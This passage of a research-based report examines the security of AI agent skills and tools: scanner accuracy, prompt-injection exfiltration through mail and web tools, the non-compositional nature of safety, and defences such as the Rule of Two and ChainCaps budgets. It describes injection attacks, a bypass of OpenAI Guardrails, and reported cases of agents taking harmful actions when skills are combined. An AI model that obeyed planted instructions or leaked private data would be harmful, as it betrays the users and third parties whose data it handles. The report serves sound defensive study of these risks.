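A user who scans the same skill again might also get a different result. Yang and colleagues ran each scanner that uses a language model three times with the same model and settings. On the skills they had reviewed from the set of 157, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict at least once for 64.3%, and SkillSpector for 57.4%. The scanners were more consistent on most of the other sets, but the reviewed skills came from real marketplaces and are among the hardest to judge.

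The test probably overstates how well the scanners work. Researchers constructed almost three quarters of the malicious skills, and scanners tended to do worse on real ones. Yang and colleagues also left out the real skills they had classified as risky or unclear, which a marketplace can't do.

Results depend heavily on the test set. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious skills from marketplaces and other sharing sites and found that 86.3% followed one pattern. A scanner that recognizes this pattern scores well on such a collection. In their tests, the share of malicious skills that VirusTotal caught changed by 66 percentage points depending on the set. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) reports a test on skills from sources excluded from training. A simple word-based classifier caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones.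 Cisco's scanner, in a local configuration, caught 2.5% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of the benign ones.

Most users also worry about more than malice. Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience label 180 skills from ClawHub without seeing the scan results. These reviewers flagged any skill with a definite problem that a person should review, whether or not it was malicious. Each of ClawHub's scanners had caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of the skills they flagged. The reviewers also flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These percentages describe a pool of 276 older skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so they may not hold for the whole marketplace.

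### An illustration of why most alarms are false

Suppose exactly 157 of the 98,380 skills in the January snapshot are malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Both rates are invented, but the 5% false alarm rate is lower than any in the table except that of ClawHub's own rules.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 149 | 8 | 157 |
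| Not malicious | 4,911 | 93,312 | 98,223 |
| Total | 5,060 | 93,320 | 98,380 |

Only 149 of the 5,060 alarms, about 3%, are right. The scanner is rarely wrong about any particular harmless skill, but there are over 600 harmless skills for every malicious one. Catching all 157 malicious skills would hardly change the percentage, but reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 13%.

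The best scanner in Yang and colleagues' test would also raise mostly false alarms in the January snapshot. In the test, 96% of its alarms were right, because 60% of the skills were malicious. Far fewer skills in the snapshot were malicious, so with the same error rates, about 2% of its alarms would be right.

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how many skills are malicious. If 4,000 were, about 45% of the alarms would be right. For comparison, the first stage of the study that confirmed the 157 flagged 4,287 skills, and the researchers confirmed 3.7% of them as malicious, although they probably missed some.

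A scanner can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In the illustration, a skill chosen at random has a 1 in 627 chance of being malicious. If the scanner passes it, the chance falls to about 1 in 12,000, provided the scanner is as good at catching new attacks. The alarms also reduce the work for reviewers. One person spending 15 minutes on each alarm could check all 5,060 in about 32 working weeks, while checking the whole snapshot would take about 12 years.

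A user who sees an alarm has no team of reviewers to check it. Yang and colleagues report that SkillSpector recommends against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub. Always following this advice would rule out almost half the marketplace, mostly needlessly if malicious skills are as rare as the counts suggest, but a user who ignores it also misses the few warnings that are correct.

### Looking at the surrounding project

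Scanners usually examine a skill by itself, but many skills belong to a larger software project. A skill that logs in to servers and deletes files may look alarming until the reader sees that it comes from a project for managing servers.

Holzbauer and colleagues tested how much this context matters. They drew a random sample of 3,000 skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model scanner had flagged as serious risks. For 2,887 of these, they could download the project's repository from GitHub, the site that hosts most of them. A language model then compared each skill with the project's documentation and code. Only 15 of the 2,887, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

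This is strong evidence that the two scanners raised many false alarms, but the other 99.48% are not necessarily safe. In the 15 cases, the repository as a whole looked suspicious, so the percentage describes projects more than individual skills. On another measure, which combined how well the skill fitted its project with how established the project was, 4.2% scored low. The model read at most 200 lines of documentation and 300 lines of other files for each skill.

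Holzbauer and colleagues also had two researchers inspect a random sample of flagged repositories. Eighteen were still available, and both researchers judged all of them benign. That is reassuring, but if 15% of the flagged repositories had been malicious, there would still have been about a 5% chance of finding none among 18. Holzbauer and colleagues call the context score a way to prioritize alarms and say it doesn't settle whether a skill is malicious.

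The method costs about one cent per skill, so marketplaces could afford it. However, it only works for skills with a public repository, so the researchers had to leave out ClawHub. It also doesn't test whether a skill does its job. A mail skill from a well-maintained office software project would do well in this analysis even if it often overlooked applications.

### Removal, and changes after review

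The 157 skills are a good argument for vetting. Neither marketplace had reviewed skills before listing them, but both removed them all after Liu, Chen and colleagues reported them. Publishing the evidence protected people who would otherwise have installed those skills later.

The researchers take the removals as independent confirmation of their findings. That may go too far, since Yang and colleagues later judged 34 of the skills benign. A marketplace that receives a detailed report of an attack has good reason to remove a skill even if it isn't certain the skill is malicious. This policy hurts a few honest authors, but it is probably right for skills that can run commands on a user's computer.

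These skills had been available for up to three months before they were removed, and deleting a listing doesn't delete the copies already installed on people's computers. Removal also depended on researchers who spent a great deal of effort on a single snapshot. When they repeated the collection later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills.

A verdict also applies only to the files that somebody examined, and 41.32% of skills on ClawHub have more than one version. A skill can go out of date even if its files don't change. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) reports that 22 of 49 skills tested no longer matched the software or web pages they relied on. One skill linked to a page that no longer existed, though it was probably correct when its author published it.

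Other changes are more dangerous. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, a third marketplace, often link to a skill's files on GitHub without keeping a copy. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose links led to seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could have taken over. The stranger could then have changed what people installed without changing the listing. One of the skills had 2,032 downloads, though the median was 25. The researchers reserved the account names so nobody else could use them, and advised the marketplaces to host the files themselves, as ClawHub does.

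*Agent Skill Security* (2026) proposes that a repository treat every update as a new submission and check its publisher, permissions and dependencies again before it replaces the old version. This would catch changes to the skill's own files, but it would be less effective for software that the skill downloads when it runs, since such skills rarely specify the exact version of everything they download.

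An organization can avoid some of these problems by copying a reviewed skill into its own catalogue and using only that copy. The grants team would know that the instructions it reads today are the ones somebody approved. But the team would also miss later corrections, so someone has to decide when a new version is worth reviewing. The author's reason for an update is a poor guide to that decision. According to *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, changes authors made for security rarely reduced the observable risk.

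## How safe components can make an unsafe system

Even if vetting worked perfectly and the grants team could trust every tool and skill it took from a marketplace, the team would still need to know whether the parts are safe together. When the steps of a workflow run one after another, anyone can add up their running times to get a limit for the whole, but safety often doesn't combine this way. A danger can depend on two or three capabilities that come from different parts, so safe parts can make an unsafe agent.

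### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the best-known case. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to text or images that an attacker could control, and some way to send data out. The tools in the mail-summary pipeline supply them as follows:

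| Tool | Private data | Text by strangers | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Searching the web and opening pages | No | Yes | Yes, in the addresses of pages |
| Sending email | No | No | Yes |

An agent with only the mailbox tool can read a stranger's instruction to forward last month's applications, but it can't forward anything, so at worst the instruction spoils its summary. An agent that can only send email can leak only what its user types. An agent with both tools can carry out the stranger's instruction. In Willison's example, an email contains instructions for the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them.

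Taking away the mail tool doesn't help much if the agent can still open web pages. The stranger could send a message asking the agent to visit a page on the stranger's site and put a sentence from an application into the address, which the site would record. Willison also counts loading an image, or showing a link for the user to click, as ways to leak data.

The mailbox already supplies two of the three capabilities, so almost any tool that reaches the outside world adds the third. Sometimes one component has all three. Willison mentions a tool for the code-sharing site GitHub that could read public comments by strangers, read private code and publish changes. A reviewer could have noticed this combination by examining that tool alone. When the capabilities are spread over several tools from different makers, each maker can truthfully say that its own product is harmless.

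This matters especially to people who assemble their own agents. According to Willison, the makers of finished products promptly fixed almost all the reported vulnerabilities to this kind of attack, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. Nobody is in a position to do this for a charity that combines one company's mail tool with another's web search.

### A theorem about safe parts

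In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) states the problem mathematically. A system starts with some capabilities and gains others by rules, such as one that gives *c* to any system with both *a* and *b*. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the system can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Some capabilities are forbidden, and a system is safe if its closure contains none of them.

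The theorem states that two safe systems can form an unsafe one. The smallest example has three capabilities, *a*, *b* and *f*, where *f* is forbidden and the only rule is that *a* and *b* together give *f*:

1. One agent has *a*. The rule also requires *b*, so the closure is {*a*} and the agent is safe.
2. Another agent has *b*. Its closure is {*b*}, so it is safe too.
3. Together they have *a* and *b*. The rule now applies, the closure is {*a*, *b*, *f*}, and the combination is unsafe.

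For the grants team, *a* could stand for reading the mailbox, *b* for sending email to any address, and *f* for sending the charity's mail to a stranger.

The problem can't arise if every capability follows from a single other one. Suppose two agents of this kind reach *f* together. Then *f* came from one capability, which came from one other, and so on back to a capability that the pair had at the start. One of the two agents brought that capability with it, and could have followed the same chain alone. So that agent was already unsafe. In symbols, if *A* and *B* are the agents' starting capabilities and cl is the closure, then

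> cl(*A* ∪ *B*) = cl(*A*) ∪ cl(*B*)

Spera states this only for agents whose closures don't overlap, but the argument works without that condition.

Rules with joint conditions are common because useful abilities need them too. Spera's travel agent can book a flight only when it has both a price and visa clearance. Spera found such joint dependencies in 42.6% of 900 sequences of tool calls from two public benchmarks, a figure that includes harmless ones like the flight booking. An automatic rule inferred the dependencies in one of the benchmarks, and people checked a tenth of them.

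Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. Logic programming uses rules of the same form, and security researchers have spent decades studying how attackers combine privileges. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) relates the framework to Datalog, an existing language for logical rules.

The claim that nobody can guarantee a system's safety by checking each component separately is too strong, as is Spera's statement that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design". Both hold when the check covers only whether a component can reach *f* by itself, but a stricter check can give a guarantee. If an administrator rejects every component that has *b*, no combination of the others can reach *f* by this rule. The charity could, for instance, ban every tool that sends anything outside, but it would then have no web search and no emailed summary.

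### What the model leaves out

The theorem's most obvious omission is likelihood. The theorem counts *f* as reached once *a* and *b* are present, whether the language model would obey a stranger's message half the time or once in a million times. Spera leaves a probabilistic version as an open problem.

The model also pools all the capabilities, as if every part could use the results of every other. In the longer of the two workflows the grants team could draw on a canvas, no agent could both read the mailbox and send email, and the final step always wrote to the team's own address. A reviewer who listed "read mail" and "send mail" for the whole workflow would still call it unsafe. The reviewer could fix this by listing "send mail to the team" as a separate, harmless capability, but then the verdict would depend on how finely someone describes the parts.

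Capabilities in the model also never expire, so it cannot represent a permission that ends when a task does. Somebody has to write the rules, too, and if nobody has thought of how two capabilities become dangerous together, the closure will look safe.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no procedure can decide, for every agent that can write and run programs, whether it will ever run a dangerous one. They construct an agent that runs an ordinary program first and the dangerous one only if the ordinary one finishes. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires predicting whether an arbitrary program finishes, which no general method can do. If memory and running time are limited, a method exists but could take impractically long. They also prove that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe in a group.

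These results are about agents in general, so a reviewer can still check a particular one. If the grants team's agent can't run code and can send data out only through a mail tool with one fixed recipient, the reviewer can be confident that it won't email a stranger.

### Counting risky pairs of skills

The theorem gives no idea of how often safe components become dangerous together. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tried to measure this for skills on ClawHub with a system they call SkillReact:

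1. They downloaded 1,520 skills. A scanner searched the text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and using credentials.
2. They defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. One is reading files and sending data. The scanner found a forbidden combination within 869 of the skills, which left 651 that were individually safe in this sense.
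3. They formed all 211,575 pairs of the 651 skills and pooled the capabilities of each pair. The scanner flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%.
4. Two language models and then a person judged 200 flagged cases, 20 for each forbidden combination.

A typical flagged pair is an expense skill that reads files and a productivity skill that uses the network. Many alarms were false because the scanner misread the text. It could count the phrase "no API keys needed" as a sign that a skill uses credentials, for example. Wang and colleagues weighted the ten combinations by how common they were and estimated that 18.2% of the flagged cases were real risks.

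A "case" here is a pair together with one forbidden combination it matches. Some pairs match several combinations, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 cases. If 18.2% of the cases are real, there are about 14,400 real risks, but fewer risky pairs. Wang and colleagues estimate about 8,600 risky pairs, or 4% of all pairs, assuming that each pair's matches are either all real or all false.

The 18.2% estimate is quite uncertain. Its statistical margin runs from 11% to 27%, and it relies on one reviewer, who saw the language models' answers first and never overruled them when they agreed with each other. The most common combination, reading files and sending data, accounts for 43% of the cases, but the reviewer accepted only 2 of the 20 examples of it. Accepting two more would have raised the overall estimate to about 22.5%.

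The 14,400 risks also come from a small part of the marketplace. At ClawHub's size in June 2026, the same proportions would give about 26 million risks. That total is a poor measure of any user's risk, because nobody installs the whole marketplace. If the 4% is right, a user who picked ten of the individually safe skills at random would have about two risky pairs out of 45. People don't install skills at random, though, and any pair would pose less risk in an agent that keeps its skills separate.

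Pooling the capabilities of skills has a more basic problem, which is that installing a skill grants no new access. A general-purpose agent that can already read files and use the network has a forbidden combination before anyone installs a skill. For such an agent, the flagged pair shows what its instructions are likely to make it do, but little about what it can do.

Wang and colleagues' experiments fit this. They gave models pairs of skills that together covered downloading a program and running it, turned off the permission prompts, and asked directly for both steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted it every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. Claude Opus 4.7 usually downloaded the program but never ran it. The researchers then sent the same request to six models from other companies, changing only which skills were installed. These models had no tools, so the test measured whether they agreed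 in writing to do it. They agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, in 12 with an unrelated pair, and in 11 with the pair that matched the request.

So the matching pair did not make the models more willing. But the user made these requests openly, and it is more worrying if a combination of skills can lead an agent to do harm that nobody asked for. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports tests closer to this case, in which one skill finds a target and another can act on it. Harm was almost absent when the agent had only one of the skills. With both, the rate of harm exceeded 90% for one model and was considerably lower for some others. Perhaps a combination matters mostly when one skill's output becomes the other's input, and little when the two are only installed together.

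### Accidents without an attacker

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for dangerous combinations that arise by accident. They studied agents that update themselves after each job, for example by saving a note to memory or rewriting a skill. In their illustration, one update adds Bob to the group of people who may use the bank accounts the agent knows about. Another adds an account to the agent's memory. Each update is fine alone, but together they give Bob access to that account.

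They ran an agent with neither update, with each one separately, and with both. They included a combination only if the agent was safe and still did its job in the first three runs. The table shows how often the agent became unsafe with both updates.

| Benchmark | Combinations compared | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
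| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

The rates vary too much to suggest a general rate, and all the runs used a single model, Qwen3-32B. Even so, this is better evidence than a count of pooled capabilities, because Zhang and colleagues examined what the agent did. It is also closer to the grants team's situation, since the team may never attract an attacker but will keep changing its agent. One colleague might add a partner organization's address to the agent's memory on Monday, and another might add "share the summary with everyone who needs it" to a skill on Thursday.

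### How the number of combinations grows

Checking every pair may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested sets of three updates and found 18 that were unsafe even though each update and each pair within the set was safe. Similarly, if three tools each supply a different one of Willison's three capabilities, the attack is possible only when all three are combined.

A system of *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 sets of three, and 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 sets of two or more.

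| Components | Pairs | Sets of three | All sets of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
| 651 | 211,575 | 45,770,725 | about 10¹⁹⁶ |

If a test run takes one minute, testing every combination that can be made from 20 components takes about two years. A 21st component would add another two years, because it can join each existing combination.

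Checking the components' declared capabilities avoids this. Wang and colleagues' checker pools the capabilities of all 20 components and compares the result with each forbidden combination in less than a millisecond. It can ignore the smaller sets because, in this model, adding a component never makes a system safer, so if the full set passes, every smaller set passes too.

Real agents don't reliably behave like that. A new skill can make a model more cautious, as may have happened when Wang and colleagues' six models agreed less often with skills installed than without. So an agent that passes a safety test with 20 components may be unsafe after somebody removes one. The quick calculation avoids the rapid growth in the number of tests only by leaving out the model's behaviour, and it depends on accurate declarations, which most skills lack.

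### Telephone features and phone apps

This problem is largely familiar to software engineers, and telephone engineers call it feature interaction. For example, one feature blocks outgoing calls to listed numbers, and another forwards incoming calls. Suppose a parent blocks a number on the home telephone, and a child calls a friend who forwards all calls to that number. Both features work as designed, but the child still reaches the blocked number. By 2002, there was enough research on such problems for *Feature interaction*, by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, to review three separate lines of it. The architectural mismatch that delayed Aesop is a related problem, but there the parts failed to work together, while the telephone features combine without error and defeat the block.

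*FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, from telephone research, stresses that some interactions are helpful and that the line between good and bad ones is often subjective.

Researchers have long looked for risky combinations of phone apps too. Wang and colleagues took the idea of checking pairs from Android research, in which an earlier team had analysed about 13 million pairs of apps.

### Rules on IFTTT

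The closest precedent for non-programmers assembling agents is IFTTT ("if this, then that"), a service that connects websites and household devices by simple rules. A rule has a trigger and an action, such as "if I take a photo, post it publicly on Flickr". *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) analysed 19,323 different rules that users had published.

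They gave every trigger and action two labels. The secrecy label describes who can find out about an event: only the user, people nearby, an online group such as the user's friends, or everyone. The integrity label describes who can cause it. A rule violates secrecy if it passes information to people who couldn't see it before, as the Flickr rule does. It violates integrity if it lets less trusted people control something that only more trusted people should. One such rule sets the user's phone wallpaper to the most popular picture in a public forum, so forum members can choose what appears on the phone.

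By this method, 49.9% of the rules were potentially unsafe. The figure falls to 37.0% without the rules whose safety depended on something the researchers didn't know, such as whether the user shares a particular folder. Usually neither half of a rule is dangerous by itself. Taking photos is private, and many people use Flickr to post pictures publicly. But someone who sets up the Flickr rule for a road trip and forgets to remove it may later publish a photo of a passport.

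Rules can also trigger each other. In an example from Surbatovich and colleagues, when somebody tags the user in a Facebook picture, one rule saves the picture to an album on the user's phone. Another rule posts new pictures from that album publicly. Together they let any Facebook user who can tag this user put a picture on the user's public page. IFTTT doesn't show users such chains, and simulated collections of 30 rules contained between one and two of them on average.

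Some chains link rules through the physical environment rather than through software. Suppose one rule turns off the air conditioning when the last person leaves home, and another opens a window when the room gets hot. On a summer day, the room heats up after everyone leaves, and the second rule opens a window in an empty house. A diagram of the data passed between devices would not show this connection.

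Surbatovich and colleagues knew their labels exaggerated the danger. They examined 200 of the flagged rules and could not think of a realistic harm for over a third. In *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020) collected the rules of 28 actual users. The labels flagged 57% of them, but when the researchers considered the context, they found that just over 3% of all the rules could lead to harmful leaks and fewer than 9% gave others a seriously risky kind of control. Many flagged rules, for example, saved data to an online folder that could have been shared, but every user the researchers asked about such a folder said it was private.

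So at most about a fifth of the flagged rules posed a serious risk, close to the 18.2% for skills. The similarity may be a coincidence, and the 28 users were mostly home-automation enthusiasts, who are probably more careful than others. Still, both studies suggest that labels alone overstate the danger several times over. Labels can also miss risks to other people. Cobb and colleagues found many rules that recorded the movements of relatives and neighbours, possibly without their knowledge. The labels didn't treat this as a separate risk because the analysis was mainly about harm to the person who wrote the rule.

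### What agents add

An IFTTT user with 30 rules has made 30 connections, plus a few chains. Surbatovich and colleagues could label each rule because its trigger and action stay the same until someone edits it. If an agent has 30 tools that all return text, its user may not have made any connections, but the model chooses among 30 × 30 = 900 possible ones during each run. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the risk in agents more to such combinations than to individual tool calls.

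Labelling all 900 connections would be possible, but the labels would be much less useful than for IFTTT. Most agents that read mail and use the web would have at least one unsafe connection, and the label wouldn't show whether the agent ever uses that connection.

Agents also let data act as an instruction. A popular kind of IFTTT rule copies every email attachment to an online folder, so a stranger can put a malicious file there by emailing it. The stranger controls when the rule runs and what it copies, but the rule's author has fixed everything else. Nothing in the file can make the rule copy a different document or send it to a different place. When an agent reads an attachment, however, the text may influence which tool the agent uses next, on which data, and for whose benefit.

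Cobb and colleagues noticed that a leak is less serious when the action can convey little information. A lamp that turns on when somebody comes home shows the neighbours only that someone is home, whereas an email can contain anything the agent has read.

The model's judgement can also prevent harm. An IFTTT rule publishes the photo of the passport automatically, whereas an agent might recognize the passport and ask first. Models also don't always follow planted instructions. In one part of Wang and colleagues' experiments, three Claude models faced such instructions in 27 trials and never attempted the forbidden action. That is encouraging, but with so few trials the true rate of attempts could still be as high as one in ten, and a shared mailbox may receive ten messages in a morning.

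On a phone, the operating system passes messages between apps the same way every time, so an analysis of two apps holds as long as the apps don't change. Wang and colleagues point out that in an agent, the result also depends on the model, so an analysis of two skills may no longer hold when the user switches models.

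## Automatic checks on data flow and permissions

Nobody can test every combination of components, but software could perhaps use declarations about the parts to work out whether the assembled agent is safe, and show the user only the result. SORASCS checked a workflow's diagram in much the same way. Several research groups have built checkers for this. Most run as ordinary software between the model and its tools and compare tool calls with fixed rules, so an attacker who manipulates the model doesn't automatically get past the checker.

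The rules have to cover an agent's actions as well as its access to each tool. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. The grants team's agent could log in correctly to the mailbox and the mail service and still send an application to a stranger.

### The Rule of Two

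The simplest check needs no labels on data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's three capabilities, recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

A session lasts until the model restarts without any of the earlier text. If an agent needs all three properties, a person should at least approve its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's "way to send data out" because it also includes harm that leaks no data, such as deleting files.

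Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. Its developers can remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment without real data. They can remove C by letting it write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft.

The grants team's agent has to read private mail from strangers, so C is the only property the team can give up. Fixing the recipient solves this for the summary. The web search is harder to restrict because every query goes to an outside company. For a travel assistant, which is a similar case, Meta suggests that the agent open only web addresses that trusted sources returned, never ones it composed itself. This would stop the grants team's agent from leaking private data through page addresses, but it could still leak data through the search queries it writes.

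Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, the agent could search the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The grants pipeline needs the opposite order, because the agent has to read the private messages to learn what to search for.

The team can apply the rule before the agent runs, using only the list of tools and their settings. But it addresses only the worst results of prompt injection. Meta notes that it doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, so an agent that regularly overlooks applications could still satisfy the rule.

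### Untrusted text between steps

OpenAI's guidance for Agent Builder, *Safety in building agents*, dealt with the text that one step passes to the next. According to the security company PromptArmor, OpenAI recommended using structured outputs and recent models, keeping untrusted variables out of developer messages, turning on the Guardrails feature, and having a person approve actions.

A developer message contains the builder's instructions to an agent, and the model should give those instructions more weight than other text. In the longer of the two drawings of the grants pipeline, one agent lists the organizations and the next looks them up. If the team inserts the list into the second agent's developer message, a sentence written by a stranger could appear to be an instruction from the charity.

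Structured output limits an agent's answer to named fields. If a field permits only "application", "question" or "other", a stranger can influence the choice but can't pass on an instruction. A field for the organization's name offers much less protection, because a stranger can call an organization anything. The team could limit the field's length, but even a short name could contain a command.

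PromptArmor got a prompt injection past a Guardrails step, and reports that OpenAI acknowledges such attacks can succeed even when users follow the recommendations. OpenAI now describes separate checks that programmers can place before the model runs, around a tool call, and on the final output. The check around a tool call is probably the most useful for the grants team. It could restrict who receives email, much like an action constraint in Workspace Agents, but somebody would have to program it.

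### From hazards to labels

Both sets of recommendations are general, but *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* describes how to derive rules for a particular agent using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation and other high-risk fields. The example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with three tools, which list events, change an event and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why, revealing private health information without any attacker being involved.

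The analysis has five steps:

1. List the people affected. Here they are the user and the other people invited to the meeting.
2. List what each of them values, and turn it into a possible loss. The user values privacy and could lose it. The others value prompt notice and could hear too late.
3. Find the behaviour that could cause each loss, such as private details in an email.
4. Write requirements. Emails about a change may contain only the essential details of the event, and the agent must promptly tell everyone invited.
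5. Turn the requirements into rules that software can check. The details of an event are private to the people invited to it, anything derived from them is equally private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. After each change, the agent must immediately send one email to every person invited.

Software needs labels to apply these rules. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* proposes giving every tool at least three labels, for what it can do, how confidential its data is, and whether its output is trustworthy. The software then uses the labels to block an action, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user. For example, it would block private data from going to a tool labelled as writing to outside systems, and ask the user about data that might identify a person.

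The privacy rule is hard to apply because everything the model has read is in one running text. Once the agent has listed the week's events, any sentence it writes could draw on any of them. The paper mentions a cautious policy that forbids email after the agent has listed events. But this agent has to list events to find a conflict and then email people about the change, so it couldn't follow both that policy and the rule about notice. The paper also suggests hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which would avoid the problem if the software can tell which events are unrelated.

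The researchers tested the rules in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Its analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place, and the agent could still move an event and notify people. The test used no language model or real calendar, so it doesn't show how many attacks the rules would stop or how much useful work they would prevent.

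The grants team could do most of this analysis without programming, but it would need help with the last step. Applicants value confidentiality, so one possible loss is that details of an application reach an outsider, which could happen through a search query that contains them. Some losses, such as a summary that omits an application, don't fit a rule about data. The method also suits only agents with one job. The researchers consider general-purpose agents too broad for precise safety requirements, which rules out agents that people extend by installing skills.

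### Permission budgets that can only shrink

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, give every piece of data a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. When an agent combines data, the result may go only where all of its ingredients may go. In symbols, if a tool *t* produces *y* from *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, then

> B(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ B(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ B(*x*ₖ)

B is a budget, and Pass(*t*) is the largest budget that the output of tool *t* may have. Each tool has a machine-readable manifest that declares Pass(*t*), the starting budgets of any data the tool brings in, and the destinations it can send to. A program between the agent and its tools tracks the budgets and blocks any call to a destination outside them.

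The program can't detect which words influenced the model's output, so it keeps one budget for everything the model has read in the session and applies it to everything the model writes.

The grants pipeline needs three destinations: T, an email to the team; S, a query to the search service; and O, an email to anybody else. Suppose the search service returns the text of web pages, so the agent never opens a web address itself. The charity gives messages the budget {T, S}. Web pages and the team's instructions may go anywhere, so their budget is {T, S, O}. No tool narrows these budgets.

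| Step | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read the team's instructions | Starting budget | {T, S, O} |
| Read the new messages | {T, S, O} ∩ {T, S} | {T, S} |
| Search for the organizations | Needs S | Allowed |
| Read the search results | {T, S} ∩ {T, S, O} | {T, S} |
| Email the summary to the team | Needs T | Allowed |
| Forward an application to a stranger, as a message instructs | Needs O | Blocked |
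| Email a youth club's public opening hours to a partner charity, as a colleague asks | Needs O | Blocked |

The stranger's instruction may well fool the model, but the program still blocks the email. It also blocks the harmless email to the partner charity because the model had read the mailbox, even though the opening hours in that email came from a web page and could have been sent to anyone.

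The colleague could start a new session, in which the agent looks up the opening hours without reading any mail. According to Jiang and colleagues, resetting the budget between tasks reduced wrongly blocked actions in difficult harmless cases from 45% to 20%.

A budget limits where data can go but not how much is sent, so the calculation also allows queries the charity would not want. Messages may go to the search service so that the agent can look up a name, but the same permission covers a query containing a whole application. If the charity removes S from the budget for messages, the program blocks that query and every search for a name, so the summary loses its background information.

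Because budgets only shrink, Jiang and colleagues can prove that combining tools never gives data a new destination. If the program allows a call without a special exception, every source that contributed data to the call permitted its destination from the start. This result is compatible with Spera's theorem that safe agents can form an unsafe system, because the budgets cover the whole system and take effect when data is about to leave. The proof assumes that the manifests are correct and that all the relevant data passes through the program.

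Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks, three times each. Without ChainCaps, between 25% and 68% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With it, at most 4.8% did, and the models completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks. An actual office would probably complete a smaller share of its harmless tasks, given how many of the difficult cases ChainCaps blocked.

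For people who don't program, the most important test is the one that compared manifests of different quality:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The attack percentages match 10 out of 11 and 3 out of 11, so the comparison may involve as few as 11 attacks. The gap is still large, and the naive manifests missed most attacks while blocking half of the useful work. The checklist result is encouraging because a platform could turn a checklist into a form.

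### Clearance and taint policies

ChainCaps decides on each tool call as it comes up. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that first checks the agent's whole set of tools before a session starts. Each tool has a policy that specifies the most sensitive data it handles (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted), whether it sends data outside the organization, and which parts of the network it may run in. The software combines the policies by taking the strictest value for each item. For example, if the most sensitive data any tool handles is Confidential, the whole session counts as Confidential.

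In clearance mode, every tool must have clearance for the session's highest level, so the software rejects a session that combines a Confidential database with a planning tool cleared only for Internal data, even if nothing leaves the organization. In taint mode, the software allows this combination but treats the planning tool's output as Confidential. Both modes reject any session that combines Confidential data with a tool that sends data outside.

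Some conflicts appear only when three tools are used together. If one may run in networks 1 and 2, another in 2 and 3, and the third in 1 and 3, each pair shares a network, but no network is common to all three. The software therefore combines the restrictions of all the tools at once.

The researchers wrote 16 policies for 32 tools and counted the combinations that the software rejects:

| Combinations | Total | Rejected in clearance mode | Rejected in taint mode |
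|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Sets of three policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

These rates measure the share of combinations rejected, not attacks stopped, because nobody ran an agent on tasks and many of the rejected combinations would be useful. The rates also depend on how the researchers classified the tools, as Schneider and colleagues explain.

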